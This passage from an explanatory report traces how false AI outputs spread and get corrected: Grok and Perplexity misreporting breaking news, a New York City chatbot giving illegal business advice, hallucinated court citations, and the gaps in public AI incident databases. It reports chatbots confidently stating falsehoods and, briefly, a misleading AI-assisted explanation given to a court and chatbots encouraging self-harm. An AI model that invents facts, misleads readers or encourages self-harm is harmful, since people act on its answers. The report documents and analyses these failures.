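Adams was right that real questions expose errors that a developer's own tests miss, but the city could have collected those questions from volunteers or had staff check the answers before users saw them. The disclaimer was a poor substitute because business owners who followed it could not use the chatbot for its intended purpose. It also did not help the people most likely to lose money, such as waiters whose employers kept their tips, because they had probably never seen the chatbot.

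The bot was still running when Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor on January 1, 2026. He decided to end it to help close a budget gap. He put its cost at about half a million dollars, though building the foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. VICE covered the decision as the end of the bot, but at the end of January, 22 months after the exposé, The Markup (2026) reported that there was still no date for taking it down. Because Mamdani presented the closure as a saving, it is unclear whether a cheaper chatbot with the same errors would have survived. Closing the bot stopped the wrong advice, but a business owner who had relied on it to set a tip policy in 2024 would learn of the mistake only by following the news.

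### Chatbots as fact-checkers of breaking news

An AI summary of liver tests can mislead people gradually over a year. But after a shooting or an air strike, most people who ask an AI model about it do so within hours, when few reliable reports exist.

Charlie Kirk died in a shooting at a Utah university on September 10, 2025. A day later, the AI search company Perplexity's X account stated that he was "still alive", according to the monitoring group NewsGuard, cited in The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Gulfshore Business quoted replies in which Grok called a genuine video of the shooting a "meme edit" and described Kirk as "fine and active as ever". Futurism reported that when a user asked whether Kirk could have survived the wound, Grok replied that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh".

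News coverage soon contradicted these denials, but a false accusation was harder to undo. Grok claimed that CNN and the New York Times had reported the name of the killer, supposedly a registered Democrat in Utah. The man with that name was a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto, who told reporters he was "shocked" by thousands of posts calling him the culprit. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the authorities released the real name. Grok eventually admitted the mistake in a reply, but other people's posts with the wrong name and face were already circulating on X, and Grok's correction did not change them.

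Crowds on social media often guess wrongly after an attack, and chatbots then repeat the guess, so Grok may have taken the name from users. Grok added the false claim that two large news organizations backed it. People also used AI answers as proof for other stories. Pro-Kremlin sources cited a Google AI summary when they spread a claim that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies. NewsGuard searched the list and did not find him, according to its report in the AI Incident Database.

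A Perplexity spokesperson responded that the company "never claims to be 100% accurate", in a statement that PrimeTimer reprinted. This describes the product honestly, but it left others to correct the false answer.

Grok made the same kind of error in 2026. After war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on February 28, a video spread showing the aftermath of a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, tracked Grok's answers about the video. Grok first placed it in Peshawar, Pakistan, after the Taliban's attack on a school there in December 2014, and claimed that it matched footage from the BBC, NBC and CNN. It then placed the video in Kabul in 2021 and repeated this as confirmed fact in several replies. Later on March 1, it told some users that the footage was recent and from Minab.

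All this happened within about a day. Users who asked last got the right answer, but those who had asked earlier were left with the wrong one, "Peshawar" or "Kabul", unless they came back. The mistake in the Kabul reply arose when Grok went from noting that only Iranian state media had reported the attack, and that nobody could verify it independently, to stating that the clip came from an old hoax. After Kirk's death, Perplexity's bot had similarly found no credible confirmation of a White House graphic announcing the death, and so described the graphic as apparently fabricated. In both cases, the bot could have accurately answered that nobody had confirmed this yet.

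ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) reviewed more of Grok's wartime replies and found that Grok made the same errors about time and place and also mistook real footage for AI-generated material. Its answers also changed with the phrasing and language of the question. That makes a repair hard to verify, because testing Grok in English reveals little about its answers in Persian.

By then the weakness was well known. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) had documented it eight months before and listed earlier errors about the India-Pakistan conflict and protests in Los Angeles. Grok may have improved in between, which lists of failures wouldn't show because they leave out the questions it got right. Still, whatever xAI changed after June 2025 did not stop Grok from making confident misidentifications in the next war.

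### A threat report that got a company blocked

In the last case, much of the reliance was probably automatic. On December 30, 2025, Koi Security published a report about a Chinese hacking operation. The report tied websites to the hackers, including one belonging to the company MeetingTV. MeetingTV alleges that Wings, Koi's AI-assisted research platform, hallucinated the connection, and that security vendors and network providers then blocked MeetingTV's services. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* records these claims as allegations.

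Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) explains that security firms commonly use each other's findings to decide which sites to block. One wrong entry can therefore cut a company off from customers who have never heard of the original report. Correcting that report is not enough, because each firm that copied the entry also has to delete its copy.

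MeetingTV seems to have understood this, because before going to court it asked Koi's leadership to update the report and to contact the other vendors that had labeled its sites malicious. It filed its complaint on March 18, 2026, eleven weeks after publication. Koi reportedly removed the reference later, stating that further checks had found no evidence for the connection. That supports MeetingTV's claim that the entry was wrong, but it does not show whether an AI system invented it, since human analysts also draw false connections.

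This damage is in one respect easier to repair than a false belief. Once someone tells the vendor about the error and the vendor deletes the entry, its software stops blocking the site, whereas a person who has read a correction may still half-believe the original claim.

### Who noticed, and how much the fixes covered

| Case | First on record as noticing | Time to first change | What changed | For people already misled |
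|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tests, Google | A liver charity, early 2025 | About six months after the charities told Google | Summaries removed for certain searches | Warnings from charities and the press |
| Login rule, Cursor | Customers | About three hours to a public reply | Login bug fixed, AI replies labeled | Reply in the thread; refunds, number unknown |
| Business law, MyCity | Two news organizations | Within four days | Disclaimer, then closure about two years later | None reported |
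| Kirk shooting, Grok | Reporters | Not reported | A reply admitting the error | None reported |
| School video, Grok | Fact-checkers | About a day, for some users | Later answers differed | None reported |
| Blocked sites, Koi | The blocked company | Not reported | Reference removed | Unclear whether vendors lifted their blocks |

Outsiders noticed the error in all six cases. This doesn't show that companies rarely catch their own false answers, because each case is known only through a reporter, a customer or a court filing. Suppose a company's chatbot develops 100 errors in a year. Staff find and fix 80 without telling anyone, 15 go unnoticed, and five end up in the newspapers after a customer complains. Newspaper readers would learn only of the five errors that customers detected, even though staff had detected 80% of the total.

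The delays have the same problem, because the record omits both quick, silent repairs, which makes companies look slower than they are, and errors that nobody has noticed yet, which makes them look faster. The cases are better evidence of what is possible. An organization can leave an answer up for months after receiving a precise written warning, as Google did, or decide to keep a chatbot after learning that it is giving illegal advice, as New York did.

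Most of the fixes were narrow. Google removed AI summaries for particular searches, and Koi removed one reference. In 2025 the charities had asked Google to suspend AI summaries on all health topics in the UK until it had resolved the problems with accuracy and safety. A suspension would have removed the false answers to reworded searches and errors that nobody had found, but also every correct summary on those topics, and Google maintains that the vast majority are accurate. A narrow block is a sensible first step while engineers work on something better, and Google says it makes "broad improvements" when Overviews lack context. But outsiders can't see whether a broader fix follows. Reporters usually retest only the searches they have already published, so a company that fixes just those will pass their checks.

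The organizations also differed in how easily they could have found the people they had misled. Cursor's bot answered by email, so the company could have searched its sent messages for other customers who had received the same rule. New York may not have known who had used its chatbot. Grok's false replies about the Kirk suspect were public, and each appeared under the post of the person who had asked, so xAI could have posted a correction beneath every one. CBS News found ten such replies.

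## False AI-generated citations in courts, government papers and consultants' reports

A chatbot's false answer becomes easier to trace once someone puts it in a court filing. The filing has a date, a signature and a known set of recipients, and courts have procedures for withdrawing or replacing documents. Opposing lawyers also have a good reason to check it, because exposing a fake precedent helps their client. Government papers and consultants' reports have a date and a publisher, but usually no list of readers and no opponent who would benefit from finding mistakes.

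The typical falsehood in these documents is a citation to an earlier ruling, a law or a study that supposedly supports a claim. Courts in countries such as the United States and India are often bound by earlier rulings, so an invented one can affect who wins. The person who relied on the model also presents its answer under their own name, so readers who see a lawyer's signature or a consulting firm's logo may have no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

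### Charlotin's count of court cases

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material by late November 2026. He began collecting them in April 2025, when he noticed how little data existed. He finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details.

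Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content. He also includes some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Many entries record no punishment. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the database flagged a professional sanction in only 116 of them. Most people in the database represented themselves, but more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

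Other counts suggest that even careful searches miss cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares Charlotin's US total in early June, 1,058, with the number of rulings that carried a hallucination warning on the two major US legal research services, 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. The counts were fairly close for federal courts but far apart for state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases, Lexis 216 and Westlaw 152.

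The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The recent figures may still rise, because he keeps finding older decisions. His total grew by 150 between October 10 and November 23, but he had recorded only 117 cases for the fourth quarter so far, so some of the additions were from earlier quarters.

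Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem because there are not that many cases "all things considered". This may be right for obvious fakes in places where people check. But as the UNC librarian points out, the count includes only people who were caught and whose court wrote about it. Nobody can calculate an error rate either, because the total number of filings written with AI is unknown. Fewer fake citations might also mean the errors have become harder to spot. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on rulings that had been set aside or conceded points the client did not need to give up.

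### Six precedents in an Indian insolvency case

In August 2024, the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loan from Jammu and Kashmir Bank. Essel argued that a corporate restructuring had moved the guarantee to a different company. The tribunal rejected this argument, citing six Supreme Court rulings. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed. In September 2025, the appeal tribunal dismissed her case and listed the same six rulings without noticing anything wrong.

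Singh's lawyer, Madhavi Divan, then told the Supreme Court of India that the rulings were fake, according to Bar & Bench's *NCLT relied on "hallucinated citations" in its judgment*. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), the judges looked up all six citations. Three did not exist. Two were real rulings but did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted. The sixth citation belonged to a real ruling with a different name, and its quoted paragraph was also invented. Checking only whether each citation existed would therefore have missed the errors in three of the six.

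The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited these rulings and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. This made the error harder to catch, because neither side had cited the rulings for the other to challenge. The citations went uncorrected for 22 months, including through one appeal.

On July 2, 2026, the Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions. It held that a decision based on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the outcome. It sent the case back and asked for a new decision, preferably within two weeks. The National Company Law Tribunal's new decision, *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited Vs Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), is dated August 24, more than seven weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling. The tribunal again opened insolvency proceedings, this time relying mainly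 on the wording of the guarantee.

The strict rule thus delayed the parties by almost two months without changing the result. A more lenient rule would let a decision stand if the fake precedents had made no difference, but a higher court would then have to guess how the first judges would have reasoned without them. Rehearing the case avoids that guess and seems worth the delay when the fake precedents supported the main disputed point, as they did here.

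The parties learned of the error because they were in the case. Others can read about it in the Supreme Court's judgment, which lists each false citation and explains what was wrong with it. The tribunal's new order records that the Supreme Court set aside the first one but does not give the reason, so someone who reads only the new order would not learn about the fake precedents.

### A law firm's motion and two judges' orders

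In Mata v. Avianca, the best-known US case, lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six rulings that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the rulings, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He also made the lawyers write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, an unusual step because it informed the people whom the falsehood was about.

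Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm that represents OpenAI, corrected similar errors much faster. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) dates the firm's emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy case to April 9, 2026. Another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell learned of them on a Thursday, called Boies Schiller on Friday to thank it and apologize, and wrote to the judge on Saturday, April 18, according to Insurance Journal (2026) and Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026).

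The errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion had been in the court record for nine days. The firm listed about 40 corrections to the motion and several related documents, which had contained wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Some of the errors were ordinary human mistakes. The firm also rechecked its other filings in the case and told the judge that it had found no other errors it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

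Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete AI training and told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Nobody followed the AI policy for this motion, and the firm's separate check of legal citations missed the errors. The correction was simple because the firm knew who the main readers were, namely the judge and the other parties. But Above the Law estimates that the liquidators in the case lost a couple of weeks in their effort to recover billions of dollars in cryptocurrency for victims of online scams.

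Judges have made the same kind of mistake. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a three-week-old opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a company lawyer pointed out false quotations and misstated case outcomes. That month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs in public education. The state's lawyers had noticed within days that the order named people who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

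The public did not get an explanation until October, when Senator Charles Grassley released letters from both judges. An intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk working for Wingate had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both orders had gone out before the usual review. Wingate had removed the faulty order from the public docket and refused the state's request to restore it. Removing an order stops people from relying on it by accident, but anyone who had already read this one could no longer compare the two versions. It would have been better to leave it in place with a clear label.

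Courts are generally more lenient with people who admit their errors. Vaquill quotes a February 2026 ruling in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in June when it fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. A lawyer whose error has come to light usually does better by explaining it at once, whereas a company may worry that publishing a full postmortem will help people sue it.

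### Government papers and consultants' reports

Outside the courts, no judge can order the author to correct a document or tell its readers. In a case Atherton dates to April 30, 2026, South Africa's Department of Home Affairs published a revised white paper that reportedly included fictitious references. A white paper sets out what a government plans to do, often before it drafts a law, so an invented study could help justify a rule that outlasts the paper. An earlier roundup by Atherton lists another South African case, in which the draft national AI policy contained fictitious references. In both cases people believed that AI had produced the references, which is plausible but hard to prove from the references alone.

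A correction to a policy paper has to reach more people than a correction to a legal brief. Officials may have copied a claim into their own briefings, and members of the public may have based their comments on it. Posting a new reference list on the department's website would fix the paper, but those readers would learn of the change only if they checked the website again.

Clients who pay for a consultant's report can get money back when it contains errors. In 2025, Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government for a report that had cost about A$440,000. The report reviewed an automated system that penalizes job seekers who miss obligations such as appointments. The employment department published the report in July. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic work that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a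 court judgment.

The department posted a corrected version in early October, about three months after the original. Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee, and the new version included a disclosure that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge was skeptical. Deloitte had replaced some single fake references with several real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claims had never been based on any particular source.

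The refund compensated the department that bought the report, but not the people who used it. That may be fair if the recommendations were sound, since readers would have lost little. But the refund was a poor substitute for telling readers about the correction. Even without knowing who had downloaded the report, the department could have sent the corrected version to the officials and organizations that received the first one.

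KPMG faces a similar allegation about a report that the AI Incident Database dates to October 28, 2025. According to Atherton's roundup, the report allegedly included hallucinated citations and inaccurate case studies of "agentic AI" (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Inaccurate case studies may do more harm than fake citations because they can be harder to check. A reader who looks up a fake citation soon finds that the paper doesn't exist, but may have to ask a company what it did with its software. A manager who copies an inaccurate case study into a proposal also spreads it to people who have never seen the report.

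### Where the lawyer's duty ends

In United States v. Farris, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool sold with Westlaw. The AI Incident Database lists the case and says CoCounsel reportedly generated false quotations. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned in April 2026 that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as quoted by Vaquill. Under US court rules and the American Bar Association's guidance, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whatever tool produced the draft.

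Such errors were common in tests of earlier tools. The UNC librarian cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although these systems look up real documents before answering. Popchanovska and colleagues cite rates of 58% to 88% for general chatbots on questions about US federal cases. Today's tools are probably better. But even at 17%, a lawyer who asks ten unrelated questions has about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer:

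1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

The case for holding the lawyer responsible is strong. A lawyer can read a cited ruling and knows what the client needs, and the court has no direct relationship with the company that made the tool. But a comparison based partly on Hicks's list shows that some checks are easier for the company than for the lawyer.

| Error | What catches it | Who can best do it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruling does not exist | Looking up the citation | Software |
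| The quotation is invented | Comparing it with the text of the ruling | Software with access to the text |
| A court has since overturned the ruling | A citator, a service that tracks later decisions | Software, with a lawyer checking the result |
| The ruling does not support the claim | Reading it | The lawyer |
| The argument hurts the client | Knowing the client and the case | The lawyer |

A legal research company already has the text of millions of rulings, so its tool should be able to flag any quotation that does not match the cited ruling. It seems reasonable to expect this check from a product sold for legal research, and to leave the lawyer responsible for interpreting the quotation and for the filing as a whole.

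Only the company that runs an AI tool can see whether other customers got the same false quotation. If the tool misquotes a ruling to 50 lawyers and a judge catches one of them, a fine might make that lawyer more careful, but the other 49 would still have the quotation in their notes. The company could search its logs, if it keeps them, and warn them. By Vaquill's count, courts rarely record enough to prompt such a search, as the tool was "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers.

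### Corrections that leave the claim or the copy

Deleting a fake citation does not correct the claim it supported. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case with a penalty of more than $110,000, lawyers removed fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing were false, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He had to pay $2,500.

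A correction can contain new false statements. The Supreme Court of India describes a British case in which the law firm Pinsent Masons gave a court an invented quotation from a statute. When the judge questioned it, the firm replied with a misleading explanation written with the help of its AI software. Someone whose error came from a model should not rely on the same model to explain it.

Correcting a false citation can also create new copies of it. Castel attached one of ChatGPT's invented rulings, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to his 2023 opinion, with a watermark to stop readers from citing it. Westlaw and Lexis loaded the text anyway and added links from its citations to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image and added warnings.

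This seems to have worked. By June 2026, other courts had cited Castel's opinion at least 265 times, but only one had cited the fake Varghese ruling, to explain the danger of hallucinated cases. Both services now put a notice above any ruling that discusses suspected fake citations. They try not to link those citations to anything, but have sometimes linked a fake case to the real ruling with the same citation number. Lexis plans to label each suspected fake with the type of error.

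These safeguards work because many lawyers look up rulings through the same few services. Policy papers and consultants' reports have no comparable service that could warn every reader. A department can replace the file on its own website, but the first version may remain in email attachments, web archives and other organizations' reports. Scientific journals have long had the same problem, as researchers continue to cite retracted papers.

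## What public incident databases record and miss

Individual cases can show how a false answer spread and what a company did about it, but not how often this happens or which responses are typical. Three public databases collect AI failures partly to answer such questions. The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit. The AIAAIC in AIAAIC Repository stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

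The AIID's founders took aviation as their model because shared accident records helped make flying much safer. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that specialist teams investigate air accidents and publish their findings, whereas AI databases rely mainly on news articles, which rarely contain enough technical detail for another company to avoid the same mistake.

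### How the databases find and sort cases

Each database defines an incident differently. The AIID accepts alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment if an AI system had a part in it, and contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. AIM calls an event an incident if AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. The AIAAIC Repository also covers ordinary algorithms and automation. The AIID could accept the invented bank's wrong deadline (90 days instead of 60) as a near harm even if every customer acted in time. AIM would classify it as a hazard until somebody missed the real deadline.

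Anyone can submit a report to the AIID through a web form, and human editors decide what to do with it. A small group submits most of the reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) count 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across, while some search for them with keyword alerts. According to Richards and colleagues, the most prolific contributors are current or former editors of the database, one of whom described stopping the search for more articles on a case after finding nothing new or running out of time.

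The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) automatically takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news service, and a language model classifies each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news. The site shows the model's summary, labels and short explanation of its decision, so readers can at least check the reasoning. This method had produced about 17,600 entries by mid-September 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AIID had. But many of them do not describe events in which something went wrong. That week's hazards included a call for regulation by the UN's human rights chief and a study that modeled chatbots as a "cognitive virus" without reporting any harm.

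Counting incidents also requires deciding which articles are about the same one. AIID editors put all reports of an event, and sometimes of a group of related events, under one number. One entry, on Discord's automated moderation system, covers more than 8,000 wrongly banned users. AIM groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so an article that appears a week later can become a second incident. AIM can also separate articles from the same day. Two of its entries dated September 12, 2026, apparently about the same occasion, report that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down AI development.

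Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, repeated this sorting for all three databases. From AIM, they kept only entries in which AI had contributed to actual harm. They also merged duplicates and counted later lawsuits as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 were only in AIM, whose site listed about three times as many entries at the time.

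| | AIID | AIAAIC Repository | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm or misuse, including by simple algorithms | Harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) |
| Who finds cases | Volunteers and editors | Editors and members of the public | Software that monitors the news |
| Who labels them | Editors | Editors | A language model |
| Main counting problem | One number may cover many events | Dates often give only the month or year | One event may have several entries |
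| Size | Numbers up to 1828 in November 2026 | 1,478 entries in the data of Popchanovska and colleagues | About 17,600 in September 2026, hazards included |

The entries record details such as the developer, the deployer, the type of harm and who suffered it. The AIAAIC Repository also has a field for responses. None of these fields shows how many people received a false answer or later saw a correction.

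### Why a cluster of entries may not be a trend

Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) added 148 entries, numbered 1471 to 1618. Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, sorts the entries into ten themes. The largest are scams and impersonation (27 entries), political influence (25), errors in legal and other formal records (19), and robots and vehicles (18).

These numbers are poor evidence of how common each harm was, and Atherton warns against using them that way, because they partly reflect what the database's staff chose to research. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. AI-made videos around an election there had prompted Atherton to read the local press and look for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. The counts alone would suggest that Kosovo had more AI-driven political manipulation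 that summer than the rest of the world combined. The search was still worthwhile because these cases would otherwise have been hard to find outside Kosovo, and similar searches in other small countries might also turn up many cases.

An entry's date can also mislead. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and the failure of Google's earthquake alerts to warn millions of people in Turkey in February 2023. A chart of entries by the month they were added to the database would place both events in mid-2026.

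Atherton published the next roundup, for August to October, on November 6. By mid-November, the AI Incident Database had reached number 1828, with 210 entries added since the end of July. That is about 14 a week, up from 11 a week from May to July. AI systems may have caused more harm that autumn, but the staff may also have worked through more old reports.

Most of the confident falsehoods in the May to July batch appeared where other people could see them. They include errors in court filings, policy papers and journalism, as well as public misjudgments such as Grok's claim that a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was a deepfake. None of the ten themes covers ordinary wrong answers to ordinary users.

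Even the record of public errors is far from complete. Charlotin's list of court cases is longer than the AI Incident Database's list of every kind of AI harm. Courts publish their decisions, but no comparable source exists for what chatbots tell people in private.

### Six filters between an error and an entry

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a case has to pass six filters to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. If a customer of the invented bank believes she has 90 days, her case could fail any of them.

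Suppose a chatbot tells a bank customer that she has longer to dispute a charge than she really does. She can detect the error only if she misses the real deadline. If she disputes the charge on day 20, the bank processes it and she never learns that the chatbot was wrong. If she tries on day 75 and the bank refuses, she might easily assume that she misread the chatbot's answer. Even if she traces the problem to the chatbot, she needs a record of the conversation, such as a screenshot.

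Disclosure may be the hardest step, because the customer would naturally complain to the bank. If the bank apologizes and reopens the dispute, her problem is over and the public never hears about it. Laws that make companies report AI incidents won't usually change this, since they cover a narrow range of serious harms and mostly do not require publication. Even if she posts her screenshot on a forum, a journalist has to write about it or a volunteer has to submit the post before a database can record it, and the case must also fit the database's definition of an incident.

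Mengesha and colleagues put no numbers on the filters, but an invented calculation shows how quickly the losses add up. If half of all cases pass each filter, the share that reaches the database is

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

or less than 2%. If instead 90% of cases pass each filter, as might be true of shocking chatbot replies on a public platform, the share is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The public case would then be 34 times as likely to appear. A single very narrow filter can also outweigh all the others. If only 1% of private errors pass the disclosure filter and half pass each of the other five, about three in 10,000 reach the database.

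The filters are connected. A chatbot reply that goes viral passes several of them at once, because the people who share it also detect the error, preserve a copy and disclose it. This sharpens the contrast between public and private errors. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to do best with sudden, dramatic, English-language cases in which a victim speaks up and AI is clearly involved. Their example of a case that would probably go unrecorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system. A chatbot that gives thousands of people a slightly wrong deadline is similar, since each person loses a little and none of them can see the pattern.

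Cases that pass every filter may still lack basic facts. Allmendinger and colleagues found when the harm began in the records for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Without that date, nobody can work out how long an error lasted before someone noticed it. Where the records also included the date the database gave the incident, that date came a median of 117 days after the harm began. The middle half of cases ranged from five to 485 days, so the median is a poor guide to the delay in any particular case. The database's date may also be that of a news article, which can appear long after the company learned of the problem.

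### Why counts can rise while answers improve

Suppose a database always caught the same share of cases. Its yearly totals would still be hard to interpret, because the number of entries depends on three things:

entries = opportunities for harm × harm per opportunity × share of harms recorded

In a hypothetical first year, people ask chatbots 10 million legal questions, 1% of the answers do harm, and the database records one in 1,000 of those harms, which gives 100 entries. In the second year, people ask 30 million questions and only 0.5% of the answers do harm, but the database records two in 1,000 harms because journalists have become more interested. That gives 300 new entries, three times as many as in the first year, although each answer is half as likely to do harm.

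Mengesha and colleagues estimate use and harm separately. In their worked example, they estimate that US conversations in which people seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm increased from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimate that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from about 60% of the total to about 33%.

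The figures are rough and rest largely on what OpenAI has published about ChatGPT. The paper applies this information to every other chatbot, including "companion" characters that are popular with teenagers and may behave quite differently. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in their estimates, a simulation gave only about a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. Most of the remaining probability was for an "unclassifiable" result.

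The database entries on the same subject give a very different impression. In AIM, the researchers found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The people in these cases had suffered physical harm and are a much narrower group than the users in the estimate, so the gap between three and 4 million doesn't measure how much goes unreported. But it helps explain why Mengesha and colleagues conclude that such private harms should be studied through surveys and data from the companies rather than case collections.

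Their method would also work for false answers. It begins with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. The bank, for example, might ask how many of the customers who ask the chatbot about card disputes get the wrong deadline each month. It could answer this from its logs if it kept them, but no one could answer it from the AIID.

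Comparing one year with the next is safer than relying on the totals, because a constant bias largely cancels out. But the AIID's bias changes with its editors' interests, as the Kosovo entries show. AIM's automatic collection may be steadier, and its site adjusts for the growth in AI reporting by showing incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has declined, but it does not account for the growth in AI use.

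### How often anyone responds

In 2023, the AIID's editors began tagging reports that contain an official response from the developer or deployer. They hoped companies would contribute details journalists could not get, as software makers do when they disclose security flaws. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found tagged responses for 48. Of the incidents added since tagging began, 5.8% had one.

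Official responses were even rarer than the number of tagged reports suggests, because the editors had applied the tag loosely. Only five of the 163 tagged reports met the database's own definition by including an official, unprompted statement from the organization responsible. Many of the others recorded what victims, parents or lawmakers said, often about deepfakes whose makers nobody had identified. Some quoted spokespeople whom journalists had approached, and who often blamed someone else. When Sports Illustrated was accused of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher blamed the outside company that had supplied them.

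The official statements include Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and Google's admission that its Gemini model had produced inaccurate historical images. The companies promised to learn from what happened but did not say specifically what they had learned. No company appears to have submitted a response to the database.

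Richards and colleagues also found that the same organization had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. This may seem surprising, since it is clear who is responsible in such cases, but with only 48 incidents the difference is about six cases. The study found no responses where a business had deployed another company's language model, as the invented bank did. This is consistent with each company being able to leave the explaining to the other, though the sample is again small.

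The 5.8% figure counts only responses that someone found and submitted to the AIID and that an editor then tagged, so it is not the share of companies that respond to their failures. The study also ended before the most detailed company postmortems of 2025 and 2026 appeared. It is good evidence that the AIID's plan to collect explanations from companies had not worked by early 2025, but weaker evidence of how companies behave.

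In Popchanovska and colleagues' data, 1,136 of 1,200 AIID entries, or 95%, mention some action after the incident. The two studies differ so much because Popchanovska and colleagues count actions by anybody, including a lawsuit, a police investigation or a promise to look into the matter. They took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the three databases and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to list the actions in it. The model found none in 2,803 articles. It then sorted 6,893 of the remaining entries into 32 types of response, with up to five types per entry. The ranges below give the lowest and highest figures among the three databases.

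| Reported response | Share of classified entries | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Court, police or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% | Lawsuits, fines, orders, official investigations |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% | Reviews of what went wrong |
| Restriction | 19.5–25.2% | Disabling, pausing or limiting a system |
| Financial and market measures | 12.6–15.8% | Compensation, refunds and settlements, but also sales bans and removal from app stores |
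| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act, staying silent |
| Apology | No separate figure | |
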